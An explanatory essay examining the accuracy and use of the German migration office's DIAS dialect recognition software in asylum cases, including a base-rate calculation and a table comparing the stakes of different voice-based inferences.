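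Germany's federal government has published accuracy figures for DIAS, its migration office's dialect recognition software, in two answers to parliament. *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2022) gives a recognition rate of about 85% for Arabic dialects, up from 80% in earlier years, and 73% for Persian and Dari. By November 2023 the Arabic rate had reached 87%, according to *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. These rates mean that DIAS picks the wrong dialect for 13 to 15% of Arabic test recordings. The government says that DIAS has no "error rate" because its reports are only indications of origin, not proof, but this is unconvincing because the way officials use a result doesn't change how often the software is wrong.

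BAMF used DIAS 29,632 times in 2022, and 22% of the reports did not support the applicant's account. Some of those applicants may have lied, so the 22% is not an error rate, but it could include many who told the truth. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 applicants give a false origin and that DIAS is right 85% of the time for everyone. It would contradict 85 of the false accounts and 135 of the 900 true ones. That makes 220 contradictions, which is also 22%, and about 60% of them would concern people who had told the truth. The government's figures don't show the real proportion.

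Results for some nationalities are erratic. Reports failed to support 8.7% of Yemeni applicants without passports in 2021 and 72.2% in the first half of 2022, when the share for Moroccans was 3.0%. The Bundesregierung doesn't say how many people these percentages cover, and the Yemeni figures could rest on as few as 23 people in 2021 and 18 in 2022. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The Yemeni applicants in 2021 and 2022 may have differed, or retraining may have changed how DIAS classifies Yemeni speech, for which it has no separate category.

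Officially, the report is one indication among several. If it contradicts an applicant, officials must raise this in the interview, where the applicant can respond. BAMF's *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, adds that linguists don't recheck the software's results. If doubts remain, BAMF can commission a linguist to analyse about 30 minutes of new speech, but it doesn't count how often it does so.

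The report may carry more weight in practice. Verfassungsblog points out that a person's dialect is often the only evidence of origin besides their own account, and that BAMF could not say exactly how officials weigh the result. Manzotti argues that an interviewer who reads a contradictory report beforehand is likely to start out suspicious. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* says the software has strongly influenced some cases. The Nuremberg technical university evaluated DIAS in 2024, but the findings were still unpublished in June 2026.

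Linguists object to the short recordings and to the idea that speech reveals a single origin. Criticizing British asylum reports, the University of Manchester's *Language analysis in asylum applications* explains that even a 20-minute phone recording is usually too short. DIAS uses about two minutes. *Duly verified?*, on Syrian refugees in Britain, argues that asking analysts to choose between two possible origins can exclude people whose speech mixes several influences. Someone who grew up near a border or spent years in another country may not fit any of DIAS's categories.

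Mark Liberman, who directs the consortium that supplied most of the training data, told AlgorithmWatch that drawing sharp lines between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto was "probably pretty much hopeless", though he stressed that he was no expert on those languages. BAMF stopped using the software for Pashto in 2023.

As Manzotti explains, the legal question in refugee cases is a person's nationality, or a stateless person's former home, whereas speech shows where someone has lived among other speakers. Even a perfect dialect test would therefore not settle the legal question. The EU's asylum agency plans a shared language tool for member states. Manzotti expects border officials to use it before any full interview, and its results could help send people into a faster procedure with fewer safeguards.

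### Accuracy, benefit and the chance to ask

The consequences of a mistake vary more between these cases than the accuracy of the inference does.

| Use of the voice | Who mainly benefits if it is right | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a transfer for a frightened customer | The customer | The customer waits |
| Use simpler wording for a childlike voice | The child | An adult gets plainer answers |
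| Lock an account for a childlike voice | The account holder | An adult loses access to money |
| Run a voice test that a patient requested | The patient | A doctor can check the result |
| Screen borrowers silently for illness | The lender | A healthy person may lose a loan |
| Check an asylum seeker's dialect | The state, and sometimes the applicant | A refugee may lose protection |

Accuracy doesn't determine which of these uses are acceptable. DIAS recognises Arabic dialects more often than the phone test recognises Parkinson's. But a patient can follow up a false alarm with an examination, while a refugee deported because of a dialect error may never get another hearing. Using simpler wording for speakers who sound like children can be reasonable even when most of them are adults. A guess about dialect is also fairly harmless when a speech recogniser uses it only to transcribe the words.

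A bank can release a delayed transfer the next morning, but it may never recover money already sent. It therefore has reason to delay a transfer when a customer sounds afraid, even when the evidence is uncertain, provided the delay is short and customers who aren't in danger can end it.

Consent matters most when someone other than the speaker benefits. Few people would want an emergency dispatcher to ask permission before noticing they were crying. A borrower has good reason to object if a lender listens for signs of depression, because she gains nothing from it.

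Organisations are most tempted to infer an attribute from the voice when they don't trust the speaker's own answer. A customer with a thief beside her can't safely say that she is being robbed, and a child may lie about her age. In both cases the system can use the voice to protect the speaker. In an asylum case, officials use the voice to test whether the speaker is lying, and a mistake harms the speaker. BAMF could still hold the interview before running DIAS, so that applicants could explain where they had lived and which languages their families spoke, and officials could read the software's report with that history in mind.
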